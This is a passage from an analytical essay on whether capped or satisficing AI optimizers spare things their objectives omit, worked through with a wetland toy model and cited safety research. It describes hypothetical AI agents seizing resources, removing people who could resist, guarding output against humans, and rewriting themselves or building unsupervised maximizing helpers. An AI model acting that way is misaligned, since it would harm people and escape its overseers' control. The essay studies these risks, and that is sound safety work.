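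The stakes are higher in kidney exchange, where programmes match patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them. When several sets of transplants tie for best, the software returns only one. Chang, Khare and Shmoys (2026) write in *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* that "the whims of solvers" therefore determine who is included. They found that choosing among exchanges with fairness in mind can shorten waiting times, and that shuffling the patient-donor pairs before each run does about as well. This suggests that the order of the list, which has no medical meaning, had been affecting how long people waited.

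In a trained agent, habit can settle ties the way search order does. Suppose an agent trained at R = 8, where the only best state has no wetland, and formed a habit of converting everything it can. At R = 15 the habit takes it to (15, 0), which scores 10. More training on the same objective gives it no reason to change, because no other state scores higher. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which presents small test environments for learning agents, makes a similar point about incomplete objectives in general. An agent has an incentive to overcome weaknesses that lose it reward, but a faulty reward function gives it no incentive to correct the fault. Training can also leave good habits. An agent that learned by imitating careful builders might go on leaving wetlands alone, since stopping would not raise its score.

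### More than one kind of random

Designers might tell the optimizer to break ties at random, but they would still have to choose a distribution. In the school example, giving each of the four selections an equal chance gives the twins a 75% chance of a place and everyone else 50%. Demeulemeester and colleagues show that giving all five applicants the same 60% chance requires a 40% probability for the selection without the twins and 20% for each of the others.

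The average amount of wetland left also depends on the distribution. At R = 15, a uniform draw over the whole triangle leaves an average of 5/3 units, a third of the triangle's height. If the optimizer first rules out states that leave resources idle, only the edge from (15, 0) to (10, 5) remains, and a uniform draw along it leaves an average of 2.5. If the optimizer instead draws output uniformly between 10 and 15, then draws the wetland uniformly from whatever still fits, the average is 1.25.

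Another rule mimics an agent with slight, accidental preferences. It adds a negligible bonus or penalty for each unit of output and each unit of wetland, with the balance between the two drawn at random. The optimizer then has a single best state, practically always a corner. If every direction of preference is equally likely, the optimizer chooses the corner with 5 units of wetland three times in eight, and otherwise no wetland is left.

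| How the optimizer breaks ties | Average wetland, R = 15 | Chance of at least 3 units, R = 15 | Same chance, R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over the triangle | 1.67 | 16% | 93% |
| Uniform over the no-waste edge | 2.5 | 40% | 97% |
| Output first, then wetland | 1.25 | 9% | 85% |
| Slight random leaning | 1.88 | 38% | 38% |

Growth makes the wetland fairly safe under the first three rules but doesn't change its chances under the last. Under that rule, the triangle's angles determine how often the optimizer picks each corner, and enlarging the triangle leaves its angles unchanged. Whether a richer economy is safer for the wetland can therefore depend entirely on which rule the optimizer uses, which isn't specified in its objective.

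People usually care about more than one omitted attribute. If K of them share the surplus of 5, each state in the optimal region divides that surplus into K + 2 parts: one for each attribute, one for output above the cap, and one for idle resources. Under a uniform draw, the parts all have the same average, 5/(K + 2). This gives the 5/3 found above for one omitted attribute and 0.5 for eight.

That average is misleadingly reassuring, because the chance that all eight attributes receive at least 0.5 in the same draw is (1/5)⁹, or about one in two million. Guaranteeing those minimums takes 4 of the 5 units, which shrinks the region of possible allocations to a fifth of its width in each of nine dimensions. A larger budget raises the chance to about 66% at R = 100, but it doesn't reach 99% until R is about 3,600. If the optimizer leans slightly in a random direction, at most one of the eight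 attributes receives at least 0.5 at any budget, because the whole surplus goes to one use at each corner of the region.

These figures also treat a wetland as a quantity, but it is an arrangement of water, peat and living things. Most ways of arranging the same materials are not wetlands, so a uniform draw over physical arrangements would do far worse than a draw over amounts. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) similarly argues that because the environment is already fairly good by human standards, a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good.

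### The cheaper of two adequate plans

An optimizer is more likely to break ties by effort than by a deliberate lottery. Suppose it can make 10 units of output in two ways. The clean method uses 12 units of resources and leaves the wetland alone. The dirty method uses 10 but destroys 4 units of wetland. The wetland starts at 5 units and takes up 5 units of the budget.

At R = 20, both methods fit within the budget. The clean method takes up 17 units, including the wetland, and the dirty one takes up 11, including the 1 unit of wetland that is left. Both reach the cap and score 10. Suppose the optimizer now loses a small amount ε for each unit of resources it uses in production. The clean method then scores 10 − 12ε and the dirty one 10 − 10ε. The dirty method scores 2ε higher, however small ε is, and the same holds at R = 200.

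Growth has made care affordable without giving the optimizer a reason for it. The clean method costs 2 extra units, which is 10% of the budget at R = 20 and 1% at R = 200. People who liked the wetland would find that an easier and easier price to pay, but the optimizer has nothing to weigh against the saving. (Designers could supply something, since any value above ε/2 per unit of wetland would reverse the choice.)

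A harmless plan can use fewer resources than a harmful one. If the clean method used 9 units, the same ε would protect the wetland. But allowing harmful plans can only lower the minimum resource use or leave it unchanged, because the harmless plans are still available. An optimizer that breaks ties by resource use will therefore do harm whenever a harmful plan uses less than every harmless one.

Leike and colleagues built an environment much like this example. An agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step, and a box stands in its way. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it is stuck for good. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent could still push it back. A second score, hidden from the agent, deducts 10 points for leaving the box in a corner. They trained two kinds of learning agent for a million steps each, and both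 learned to collect high rewards without regard to whether the box could be moved back.

The reward for reaching the goal has a ceiling, so the agent can't earn more of it by trapping the box. The step penalty, which Leike and colleagues included to encourage the agent to finish sooner, favours the short route. They also made the agents value a reward 1% less for each step of delay, to keep the learning algorithm stable, so the short route would have been slightly better even without the penalty. Neither the penalty nor the discount was chosen with boxes in mind. The difference of a point or so between the routes is not tiny. If it were only a millionth, an agent that learns by trial and error might never detect it, and habit or chance would then determine which route it took.

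Trained agents also damage things that don't affect their reward. In an example from *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an agent earns 1 point for entering a goal, and its reward doesn't depend on some fragile patterns of green cells nearby. The trained agent destroyed them on its way.

### Unmentioned variables at extreme values

In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) warned that a system optimizing a function of only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". He compared this to the stories of King Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice, in which people get exactly what they asked for. The best-known reason is the competition for resources behind Theorem 1, but that competition ends once the optimizer reaches its cap.

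Extreme values can still turn up, because some optimization methods tend to produce them. Rothberg (2025), in *Backing PDHG into a Corner*, describes which solutions different algorithms for linear problems reach when many solutions tie. The simplex method finds solutions at the corners of the tied region, while interior-point methods finish at its centre. A newer method called PDHG has no built-in tendency towards either. On the wetland problem at R = 15, the simplex method would therefore leave 0 or 5 units of wetland, and an interior-point method would leave about 1.6.

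In practice, users of interior-point methods usually end at a corner too, because a further step called crossover moves the solution there. *Concurrent Crossover for PDHG* (2025) reports that users rarely turn this step off. Corner solutions put most variables at their limits, which makes them compact to store and easy to update after a small change to the problem. Rothberg tested a way of steering PDHG towards a corner by holding the original objective at roughly its best value and then optimizing a random one. This is almost the same as the slight random leaning in the table, and engineers would use it to save computing time.

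Exact ties are also easily broken. *Spontaneous Reaction Silencing in Metabolic Optimization* (2009), which studies mathematical models of cell metabolism, reports that the linear objectives that produce ties have measure zero, so coefficients drawn at random would almost certainly give a single best solution, at a corner. An objective such as min(x, 10) is flat because the wetland's coefficient is exactly zero, and adding almost any small linear term would break the tie.

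But people often write exact zeros into objectives, so ties are common in real problems. Rothberg collected 63 large models that appeared to have very large sets of tied solutions. *Model-driven elucidation of the inherent capacity of Geobacter sulfurreducens for electricity generation* explains that a metabolic model can have infinitely many patterns of reaction rates with the same best score. Reactions can run round a loop without affecting the score, so when modellers compute the range each rate can take, some of the values are large or even extreme with no benefit.

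Another part of the agent may also settle a choice that its objective leaves open. In an example from *Edge instantiation*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, people want an agent to put four buckets of water in a cauldron, and it accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.999. Flooding the whole room also passes that test. If one of the procedures that suggest plans favors those that use less disk space, and the plan to flood the room is shorter, the agent floods the room. The objective is indifferent between the two plans, but an earlier stage has already ranked them. Capping the final objective does not remove that ranking, and designers may not know that the earlier stage exists.

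### Does indifference make an optimizer harmless?

A defender of caps can reply that an agent with nothing to gain from harming the wetland has no motive to harm it. This improves on the uncapped case, where the optimizer gains from every unit it drains. A small penalty for effort strengthens the reply, because draining a wetland takes work. If there are enough idle resources to reach the cap, and they are at least as easy to use as the wetland, the optimizer has a reason to use them first and then stop. Armstrong's agent would likewise skip the cream cheese, which is much more trouble than pressing a button. Growth should also help, because the wetland is less likely to be the easiest thing to use when there are more idle resources.

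But an indifferent agent has no motive to avoid harm either. The gridworld agent had no motive to trap the box, but trapped it because the box was on the shortest route. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warns that an agent whose objective covers one aspect of its environment might cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage" in its task. So the defender's reply is convincing for wetlands that are out of the way, but much weaker for a wetland on the cheapest building site or beside a factory that saves money by polluting it.

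The optimizer also faces such choices repeatedly, and a drained wetland stays drained. If each year's decisions carry a 1% chance of destroying it, the wetland has a 37% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. If growth makes destructive plans less convenient, so that the annual chance starts at 1% and falls by 3% a year, the wetland has about a 72% chance of lasting indefinitely. If growth instead brings more building projects, each with a small chance of destroying the wetland, the annual risk may rise. The size of the surplus doesn't determine whether the risk falls or rises.

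The reply also assumes that an optimizer at its cap has no further use for the wetland's resources.

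## Why might an optimizer at its cap still want more resources?

An optimizer that believes it has made its 10 units can be wrong. A faulty counter or a false memory could hide a shortfall, so using resources to check has some value even when making more units has none. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose programmers ask for one million paperclips instead of as many as possible. Bostrom argues that a reasonable AI never assigns exactly zero probability to having failed, so it expects slightly more value from counting the paperclips again than from stopping.

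An earlier paper of his used a goal of only 32 paperclips. As the forum discussion *A Little Puzzle about Termination* quotes it, the agent runs one batch of tests after another and keeps acquiring resources for them, so long as no other action has a higher expected utility. The argument has four premises:

- The goal concerns the world and not the agent's beliefs about the world.
- The agent's doubt never reaches zero.
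- More resources reduce the chance of failure.
- Nothing else in the objective makes those resources costly to use.

Designers usually want the first premise to be true, because if the goal were only to be confident of having made the paperclips, an agent could achieve it by tampering with its own memory.

An optimizer at its cap may still want resources to check that it has reached the cap, because no finite number of imperfect checks can make it certain. Suppose the agent starts with odds of 99 to 1 that it has made the full amount. A check always passes if the amount is right and passes half the time if it is wrong, so each pass doubles the odds. After ten passes they are 101,376 to 1, which still leaves some doubt. A computer that stores the chance of success in standard double-precision arithmetic would round it to exactly 1 after 48 passes. Designers could hardly rely on this rounding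 to stop the checks, since an agent that stored the chance of failure instead could continue far longer.

Extra resources can reduce an agent's chance of failure by letting it check for faults and repair the ones it finds. Checking alone does not, on average, change how likely the agent thinks failure is, because the small chance of bad news balances the reassurance of a pass. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) connects this to Good's theorem, which shows that free information never has negative value for a maximizer of expected utility, since the agent can always ignore it and do what it would have done anyway. But information has no value if no possible result would change what the agent does, so checking helps only while a repair is still possible.

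One participant in the forum discussion argues that the agent's main remaining doubt would soon be about what the user meant by a paperclip, and that asking the user would settle this better than acquiring more hardware. Another replies that the agent would ask the user and then still do everything else that might help.

### How doubt removes the ties

In the wetland example, let success (10 units of output) count as 1 and failure as 0. Let p be the initial chance of an unnoticed shortfall, and suppose that each unit of resources spent on checking finds and repairs half of whatever faults remain. If the optimizer spends its whole surplus this way, its expected score is

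1 − p·2^(−(R − 10)).

With p = 0.01, this is 0.99 at R = 10, about 0.9997 at R = 15 and about 0.99999 at R = 20. It keeps rising with R but never exceeds 1. Apart from its scale and starting point, it has the same form as 1 − e^(−x/5), the bounded objective under which the optimizer drained the wetland at every budget.

To see what happens to the wetland, let a be the total resources the optimizer uses for production and checking, so that a + y ≤ R. Above 10 units, the expected score is 1 − p·2^(−(a − 10)), which is continuous and strictly increasing in a. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1 therefore applies again, with a as the included attribute and y as the omitted one, and y falls to 0. Instead of a triangle of tied states, the optimizer now has a single best plan, which uses 10 units for production and R − 10 for checking.

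As the optimizer's resources (R) grow, the wetland becomes less useful to it but never useless. Draining a 5-unit wetland cuts the chance of failure from 1% to about 0.03% at R = 15, and from about 3 in ten billion to 9 in a trillion at R = 40. Few people would sacrifice anything for an improvement that small, but the optimizer still has a reason to drain the wetland because it loses nothing it values by doing so.

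An optimizer may also want extra units because it is unsure whether the ones it has made are sound. A forum participant suggests that Bostrom's machine would make more than 32 paperclips, as a reserve. If each unit has an independent 1% chance of a hidden defect, a batch of 10 has no defects only 90.4% of the time. A batch of 11 contains at least 10 sound units 99.5% of the time, and a batch of 12 does so 99.98% of the time. Under min(x, 10), the 11th unit is therefore quite valuable unless the optimizer is certain that the first 10 are sound. Asking for exactly 10 units removes the reason to keep a reserve, but the optimizer still has a reason to check its work.

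### Defending the result

An optimizer that is certain its goal is met now may still want more resources to keep it met in the future. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a superintelligence that cares only about painting one particular car red. It could spend energy making extra sure that the car was red, then build defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue. The supplement adds that an AI with anything to protect until the end of time might gather matter for defences against aliens who could arrive in millions of years.

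Over long periods, this motive can be much stronger than the motive to check. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance each year that something destroys the 10 units of output. The output then has a 99.9% chance of lasting a thousand years, a 37% chance of lasting a million, and almost no chance of lasting a billion. An optimizer that has to preserve its output for a billion years therefore starts with near-certain failure, compared with a 1% chance of failure when miscounting was the only risk. If each unit of defence halves the annual risk, 20 units raise the chance of lasting a million years to 99.9999%, and 30 units give the same chance of lasting a billion.

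Whether an optimizer has a reason to guard its output depends heavily on how its objective is worded. An optimizer scored once, on the day it finishes, gains nothing from guarding its output afterwards, but one whose objective requires 10 units to exist at all times has to keep guarding them.

People can also be a threat to an optimizer that doesn't need anything they own. The supplement points out that an AI might see humans as dangerous even if they didn't want to compete with it, because they could build another superintelligence that did. Growth could strengthen this motive, since a richer society can build rivals more cheaply, even though it also has more to spare for wetlands.

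### Taking from a region it is indifferent to

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues in order to reach some other goal, such as security or resources. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a world made up of separate regions. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one, and its actions can use up resources or produce new ones. Its utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the regions' final states. The agent is indifferent to a region if it assigns the same utility to every state of that region.

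Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it gives back all the resources it uses and yields new ones at some point. Building solar panels would qualify if they eventually returned more energy than it took to make them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three results about such plans:

- If the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there is compatible with one of its best strategies, then at least one best strategy extracts resources from the region.
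- If those resources also make possible a higher score elsewhere than the agent could reach without them, every best strategy extracts resources from the region.
- If the agent does care about the region, every best strategy still does so when the gain elsewhere is greater than the most that the region's condition could matter to the agent.

The difference between "at least one" and "every" corresponds to the difference that doubt makes to a capped optimizer. When the optimizer is sure of its 10 units, extra resources cannot raise its score, so it may drain the wetland or leave it. When it has doubts, extra resources do raise its expected score, so every best plan drains at least some of the wetland, provided that draining yields more than it uses. (The model itself contains no uncertainty. Applying it here means treating the reliability of the output as another region that improves as the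 agent spends resources on it.)

Their worked example, the Bit Universe, also shows how an agent can run out of uses for resources. Each region is a row of m bits, and the agent wants bits to be 1 in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit, destroying it to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. The agent burns all the bits, or all but one, in the region it is indifferent to if the other regions contain at least m zeros. But if that region has 100 bits and the others contain only three zeros, burning three bits provides all the energy the agent can use, so it has no reason to burn the other 97. It would have a reason if it could always use more energy to check its work.

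Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that abundant resources elsewhere may not lead powerful agents to leave people alone. They accept that an agent might find far more energy in space than on Earth, but it could take both. To show that it would ignore the Earth, one would have to show that stripping the biosphere takes more resources than it yields. They doubt this, because each square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds about 100 million more in living matter.

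The philosopher David Thorstad finds these results unsurprising. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he remarks that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. He also objects that designers choose how much weight an agent gives to each region, so they could give the human region a large weight. One remedy he mentions is bounding the agent's utility, which would make robbing one region to benefit another less attractive.

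A bound alone does not protect a region that has no weight, because checking can always raise a bounded score a little further. But a bound combined with even a small weight protects the region quite well. In the wetland example, the optimizer can never gain more than 0.01 from checking, because its initial doubt was only 0.01. If it valued an intact wetland at slightly more than 0.01, it would not drain the whole wetland at any budget. At R = 40, a value of a billionth would be enough. Such an optimizer has less reason to drain the whole wetland as its resources grow, because it gains less from taking the last few.

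### When is another check worth the risk?

The premise that an optimizer gives up nothing by using more resources is the easiest to challenge. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, J. Dmitri Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, he writes, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. When Gallow models an agent with randomly chosen desires, he finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance, the tendency behind endless checking, but no general bias towards acquiring resources.

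Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that anyone predicting a catastrophe has to show that an agent would pursue resources to a catastrophic extent, not just that resources would be useful to it. Most people pursue some money, for example, but very few pursue world domination. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law.

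These objections are strong against a general claim about all intelligent agents. They have less force against the optimizer in the wetland example, which by construction has no other values. But even that optimizer has one thing to lose, which is its score. Suppose it has to take each extra unit of resources from someone, and that each seizure has a chance r of provoking people to destroy the output. The nth round of checking lowers the chance of failure by p·2^(−n), so the optimizer goes on while

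p·2^(−n) > r.

With p = 0.01 and r = one in a million, the 13th round is worth about 1.2 in a million. The 14th is worth only about 0.6 in a million, which is less than r, so the optimizer stops after 13 rounds. By then it has used 23 units, including its output, so a wetland of 5 units survives at any budget of 28 or more.

| Chance that a seizure provokes failure, r | Rounds of checking | Budget needed to spare a 5-unit wetland |
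|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0 | 15 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 18 |
| 1 in a million | 13 | 28 |
| 1 in a billion | 23 | 38 |
| 1 in a trillion | 33 | 48 |
| 0 | no limit | none is enough |

Bostrom's conclusion that checking never ends holds only if checking has no downside at all. Even a very small downside ends it quite soon, and making the optimizer a thousand times safer from resistance adds only about ten rounds of checking.

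A more capable agent does not necessarily check more, either, because the number of rounds depends on the ratio p/r. A better-designed agent may be harder to resist, which lowers r, but it may also make fewer mistakes, which lowers p. If both fall a hundredfold, the agent still stops after 13 rounds.

The optimizer keeps checking for longer if the benefit of each additional check shrinks more slowly. Repeated checks with the same camera, for example, can share the same flaw. Suppose that n rounds reduce the chance of failure to p/(1 + n) instead of halving it each time. The optimizer then stops after 99 rounds at r = one in a million, and after 99,999 at one in a trillion. How much surplus it needs therefore depends on how quickly its evidence improves, which cannot be determined from the objective.

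The order of events also matters. Take the optimizer that stops at 13 rounds with a budget of 28, which is just enough to spare the wetland. Suppose it becomes safer from resistance, so that r halves every year while the budget grows by 2%. Each halving makes one more round worthwhile, but the budget at first grows by only about half a unit a year. The wetland is gone by year 14, but the budget doesn't catch up with the optimizer's needs until year 45, so the later surplus can't save it.

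An optimizer held back by resistance may also try to remove that resistance. After 13 rounds, its total chance of failure is about 14 in a million, 13 of which come from the seizures themselves. Removing everyone able to resist first would let it check as much as it liked, but would improve its prospects only if the attempt had less than a 14-in-a-million chance of failing. A maximizer of x would accept much worse odds for a large enough gain in output. The capped optimizer starts with a 99% chance of success, so it would refuse any plan with more than a 1% chance of failing. The cap therefore deters only risky seizures of power.

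In an essay series on the alignment problem, Joe Carlsmith compares an AI deciding whether to seek power to an employee who could steal $10 million from her company. She weighs how much she wants the money against her satisfaction with her job, her dislike of stealing and her fear of being caught. An AI that could easily take over the world by many different routes would hardly need to fear failure, and could probably find a route it didn't object to. Even a very weak reason to take over could then be enough. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that the first superintelligence would be in that position, but far from obvious, because many slightly weaker AIs would already exist and could help restrain it.

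Designers can also add a penalty for using resources to the objective, as one participant in the forum discussion proposes. A penalty of a millionth of a point per unit of resources has the same effect as r and stops the checking after 13 rounds. Unlike the risk of resistance, the penalty doesn't shrink as the agent gets stronger. It has to cover resources used by any other agents the optimizer creates, or the optimizer could avoid it by delegating.

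The answer given with the puzzle is a rule that stops the agent once its confidence passes a set level, whether or not the agent knows it has passed that level. Such an agent is a satisficer, and several participants doubt that the rule would survive in an agent that can rewrite its own code.

### Does a deadline help?

Gallow asks readers to imagine a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It would be irrational for this agent to hoard resources or develop advanced technology, because doing so would delay the delivery. Gallow uses the example to show that such goals exist, and doesn't claim that they are common.

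Telling an agent to deliver milk as soon as possible protects everyone only until the milk arrives. The instruction limits how long the agent takes over the delivery, but not how long it cares whether the delivery succeeded. If the agent has any doubt that it delivered the right milk to the right door, it has a reason to check, because late milk is better than none. At that point delay matters to it only if it finds a mistake, and it is in the same position as the agent with a million paperclips.

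A fixed deadline limits an optimizer's reasons to acquire more resources. If the goal is to deliver the milk within ten minutes, nothing the agent does after that can change whether it succeeded. It then has no reason to guard the milk, or to gather more information about the delivery, since a late correction would not count. It also has little time before the deadline to build anything large. Carlsmith makes this last point about an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task, which might benefit from hacking into extra computers but might not have time to. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, notes that short horizons make investing in infrastructure less worthwhile than working directly on the task.

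A deadline protects other resources only when combined with a limit on quantity. An agent told to make as many paperclips as it can in ten minutes would use everything it could reach in that time. Even with both limits, the protection depends on how much the agent can do before the deadline, which may increase as the economy grows. An optimizer that can seize one unit of resources a minute gets 10 units in ten minutes, but in a more automated economy it might get thousands. A deadline can also cause damage by making the agent hurry. For example, the agent might drain a wetland because the method that spares it is slower.

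Strictly speaking, Bostrom's argument can still apply after the deadline, because an agent that is never certain of anything can't be certain that the deadline has passed. Suppose it sees a one-in-a-million chance that its clock is wrong and there is still time for repairs. With p = 0.01, all further checking combined can then gain it at most a hundred-millionth of a point. An agent that saw no downside to checking would still continue. But a penalty of a millionth of a point for each unit of resources stops it immediately, whereas the same penalty without a deadline would allow 13 rounds. The risk of resistance doesn't stop it early, because nothing can spoil the delivery any more if the clock is right. That risk therefore shrinks by the same factor as the benefit of checking, and the agent still goes through 13 rounds.

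Many useful tasks can't have short deadlines. Carlsmith's examples include helping a company grow over five years and managing a retirement portfolio. For continuing work, designers might set a fresh target each year, say 10 units, so that the optimizer always has future years to lose. Suppose a provoked failure would wipe out a hundred years of output, while a miscount would spoil only one. The expected loss from each seizure is then a hundred times as large relative to its expected gain, and the optimizer stops after 6 rounds instead of 13. But if it can reuse the seized equipment every year, the benefit also lasts a hundred years, and the optimizer again stops after 13 rounds.

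Designers may also fail to give an agent the time horizon they intended. Carlsmith suggests that an AI trained to be harmless might interpret harmlessness as minimizing harm even in the distant future. Such an AI could finish every task on time and still have a reason to gather resources afterward.

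## Is a satisficer safer than a maximizer with a capped utility function?

A rule that stops an agent at a set level of confidence is a form of satisficing, the word the economist Herbert Simon used in 1956 for settling on an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. Searching takes time and effort, so stopping early can be the best policy overall. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell describes Simon's rule as, in effect, a way of maximizing (*Willpower Satisficing*, 2017). But writers on AI usually mean an agent that would settle for good enough even if finding something better took no time or effort.

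Suppose designers want 9 paperclips. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected number of paperclips, E[x], is at least 9. A capped maximizer picks the plan with the highest expected value of min(x, 9). The capped maximizer therefore applies the limit to each possible outcome before averaging, while the satisficer applies it only to the average. A comment on Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) gives the example of a 10^(−100) chance of 10^101 paperclips. The expected number is 10, so the satisficer accepts this gamble, although it will almost certainly produce nothing.

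| Plan | Expected paperclips | Expected value of min(x, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 paperclips for certain | 9 | 9 |
| 90% chance of 10, otherwise none | 9 | 8.1 |
| 10^(−100) chance of 10^101, otherwise none | 10 | 9 × 10^(−100) |

The satisficer accepts all three plans, and the capped maximizer chooses the certain 9. But Armstrong points out that the satisficer has the advantage of being able to stop once it is 90% sure it has made ten paperclips. The capped maximizer always gains something by becoming more certain, as does the agent in *Superintelligence 12* whose only goal is to make ten paperclips.

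Each agent is safer in one respect. The satisficer doesn't need to use surplus resources to make success more certain, but it might use up the wetland on a gamble that will almost certainly fail. At R = 15, a plan that uses the whole budget for a one-in-a-billion chance of 10 billion units of output has an expected output of 10, so it passes a threshold of 9.

Designers can get both advantages by putting a threshold on a capped score. Let the agent accept any plan for which the expected value of min(x, 10) is at least 9.9. The long-shot gamble scores almost nothing, and the agent can stop while some doubt remains. The threshold has to be lower than the cap, because the agent could meet a threshold of 10 only if it were certain of success. Suppose again that the output has a 1% chance of failing completely and that each unit of checking halves this chance. The agent then meets its threshold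 of 9.9 without any checking. If designers tolerate only a one-in-a-million chance of failure, it needs 14 units of checking, and a 5-unit wetland can survive at any budget of 29 or more. The satisficer can stop there even if further checking carries no penalty. But it doesn't have to stop, because a plan with 100 units of checking also meets the threshold.

One reply to Armstrong's post describes an agent that must never let its expected score fall below a threshold once it has reached it. Such an agent could blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, because its expectation would never change without new information.

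### Would a satisficer rewrite itself?

Armstrong's main argument is that a satisficer could reach its threshold by turning itself into a maximizer. A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so expected utility is at least as high with a maximizer in charge. If reaching the threshold takes a complicated strategy, the easiest plan for a satisficer that can edit its own code may be to become a maximizer and let the maximizer carry out the strategy. Armstrong makes an exception for cases where other agents penalize it specifically for being a maximizer. Otherwise, he concludes, people should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers unless very well-written criteria prevent such tricks.

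The inequality shows that the agent would find it acceptable to rewrite itself, but not that it needs to. A commenter, BruceyB, gave an example in which it does. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. Sally knows she would accept the 9 because it meets her threshold. Her expected prize as a satisficer is therefore (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below the threshold. A maximizer would turn down the 9 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets it, so Sally rewrites herself as a maximizer.

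Another commenter objects that the example depends on confusing the two kinds of agent. A capped maximizer with a cap of 9 gets no more utility from 10 paperclips than from 9, so its expected utility is 8.5 either way and it gains nothing by changing. A satisficer, the commenter argues, would be satisfied from the outset because the game offers an expected 9 paperclips.

The objection is right about the capped maximizer, but it is right about the satisficer only if Sally can choose a whole strategy in advance and keep to it. If she decides afresh at each step, she will take the 9 when the host offers it, and she can foresee this before the coin toss. She can rewrite herself to make sure she turns it down. An agent that already commits to whole strategies doesn't need to rewrite itself, but Armstrong notes that it would behave like a maximizer anyway in a game like this. According to a reply,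 the resemblance is only partial, because the agent's original tie-breaking rule still applies whenever several strategies reach the threshold.

The example also works only for a narrow range of numbers. If the losing prize is L, Sally expects (L + 9)/2 as a satisficer and (L + 10)/2 as a maximizer. She needs to rewrite herself to reach 9 only if L is at least 8 but less than 9. If L is below 8, she falls short even as a maximizer, and if L is 9 or more, she succeeds as a satisficer.

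A satisficer should have reason to become a maximizer less often as its resources grow. If it has to produce 9 units of output from 9 units of resources, a single mistake makes it fall short, and it might well do better as a maximizer. With 90 units of resources, it can waste nine tenths of them and still reach the threshold, so becoming a maximizer is just one acceptable plan among many less drastic ones.

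One commenter suggests scoring the agent 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. A paperclip maximizer would overshoot this range, so the agent would avoid becoming one. But the 10^(−100) gamble still scores 1, because its expected number of paperclips is 10. The upper limit also applies only to paperclips, so it doesn't stop the agent from using up other things.

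### Building a helper that works harder

A satisficer can build a maximizer without changing itself, which a participant in the same discussion considers the real problem. Building a helper that maximizes and gathers resources is fairly often a simple way to reach a threshold, and the helper may keep running unsupervised afterwards. In the wetland example, a satisficer that needs 9 units of output from a budget of 100 could make them itself and leave the wetland alone. It could equally well build a maximizer of x, which would make 100 units and leave no wetland.

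Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* defines an agent as reflectively stable in some respect if it would build only successors that think the same way in that respect. A paperclip maximizer is stable in caring only about paperclips. A satisficer isn't stable, because it will approve of building another satisficer but may also approve of building a maximizer. The change from satisficer to maximizer is hard to reverse, since a maximizer would not normally approve of becoming a satisficer, so even a small chance of it on each task adds up over many tasks.

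A capped maximizer has a little more reason than a satisficer to be careful about its helpers, because an uncapped helper would take gambles that the capped maximizer would refuse. With a cap of 9, an even chance of 40 units or nothing is worth only 4.5 to the capped maximizer, so it would prefer a certain 10. A satisficer with a threshold of 9 would accept the gamble, because the gamble's expected output is 20. However, the capped maximizer is cautious only about risks to its own 9 units, so it would not object to a helper that secures those first and then converts the wetland.

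In *Can we just make it lazy?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument about AIs that dislike effort. They imagine a very lazy person who sees an easy way to create a harder-working mind and hand over all the work. An AI that minimized its own effort would have a reason to build a helper whenever this took less effort than the job. If the job takes 10 units of effort a year and the helper takes 50 to build, building it saves effort after five years, and technical progress may make it easier to build. An AI that did enough and then stopped, without trying to save effort, would have no such reason to build a helper, but it would not object to building one. Yudkowsky and Soares add that it would not mind "curing" itself of its laziness if there were a lazy enough way to do so.

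*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* predicts that if a huge international effort penalized an AI, over many practice problems, for doing more than each problem required, the result would be something like a surface patch. The patch would not last once developers had pushed the AI far enough to cure cancer, for example. The paper's main reason is that planning that pushes the world in some direction has a simpler and more stable structure than planning that pushes only a little and also avoids building anything that pushes harder. The paper describes this as a recurring lesson of research on the problem but offers no experiment or proof, and the prediction is mainly about AIs far more capable than people.

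Laziness protects things less as technology improves, because smarter and better-resourced people or AIs can get much more done with the same effort. An agent that is too lazy to drain a wetland with a shovel may not be too lazy to order a fleet of machines to do it.

Designers could try to forbid maximizing helpers, but the ban would have to cover other dangerous machines too. Another commenter mentions a self-copying machine that makes paperclips, which could be far from being a maximizer and still be extremely dangerous.

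### Counting the acceptable outcomes

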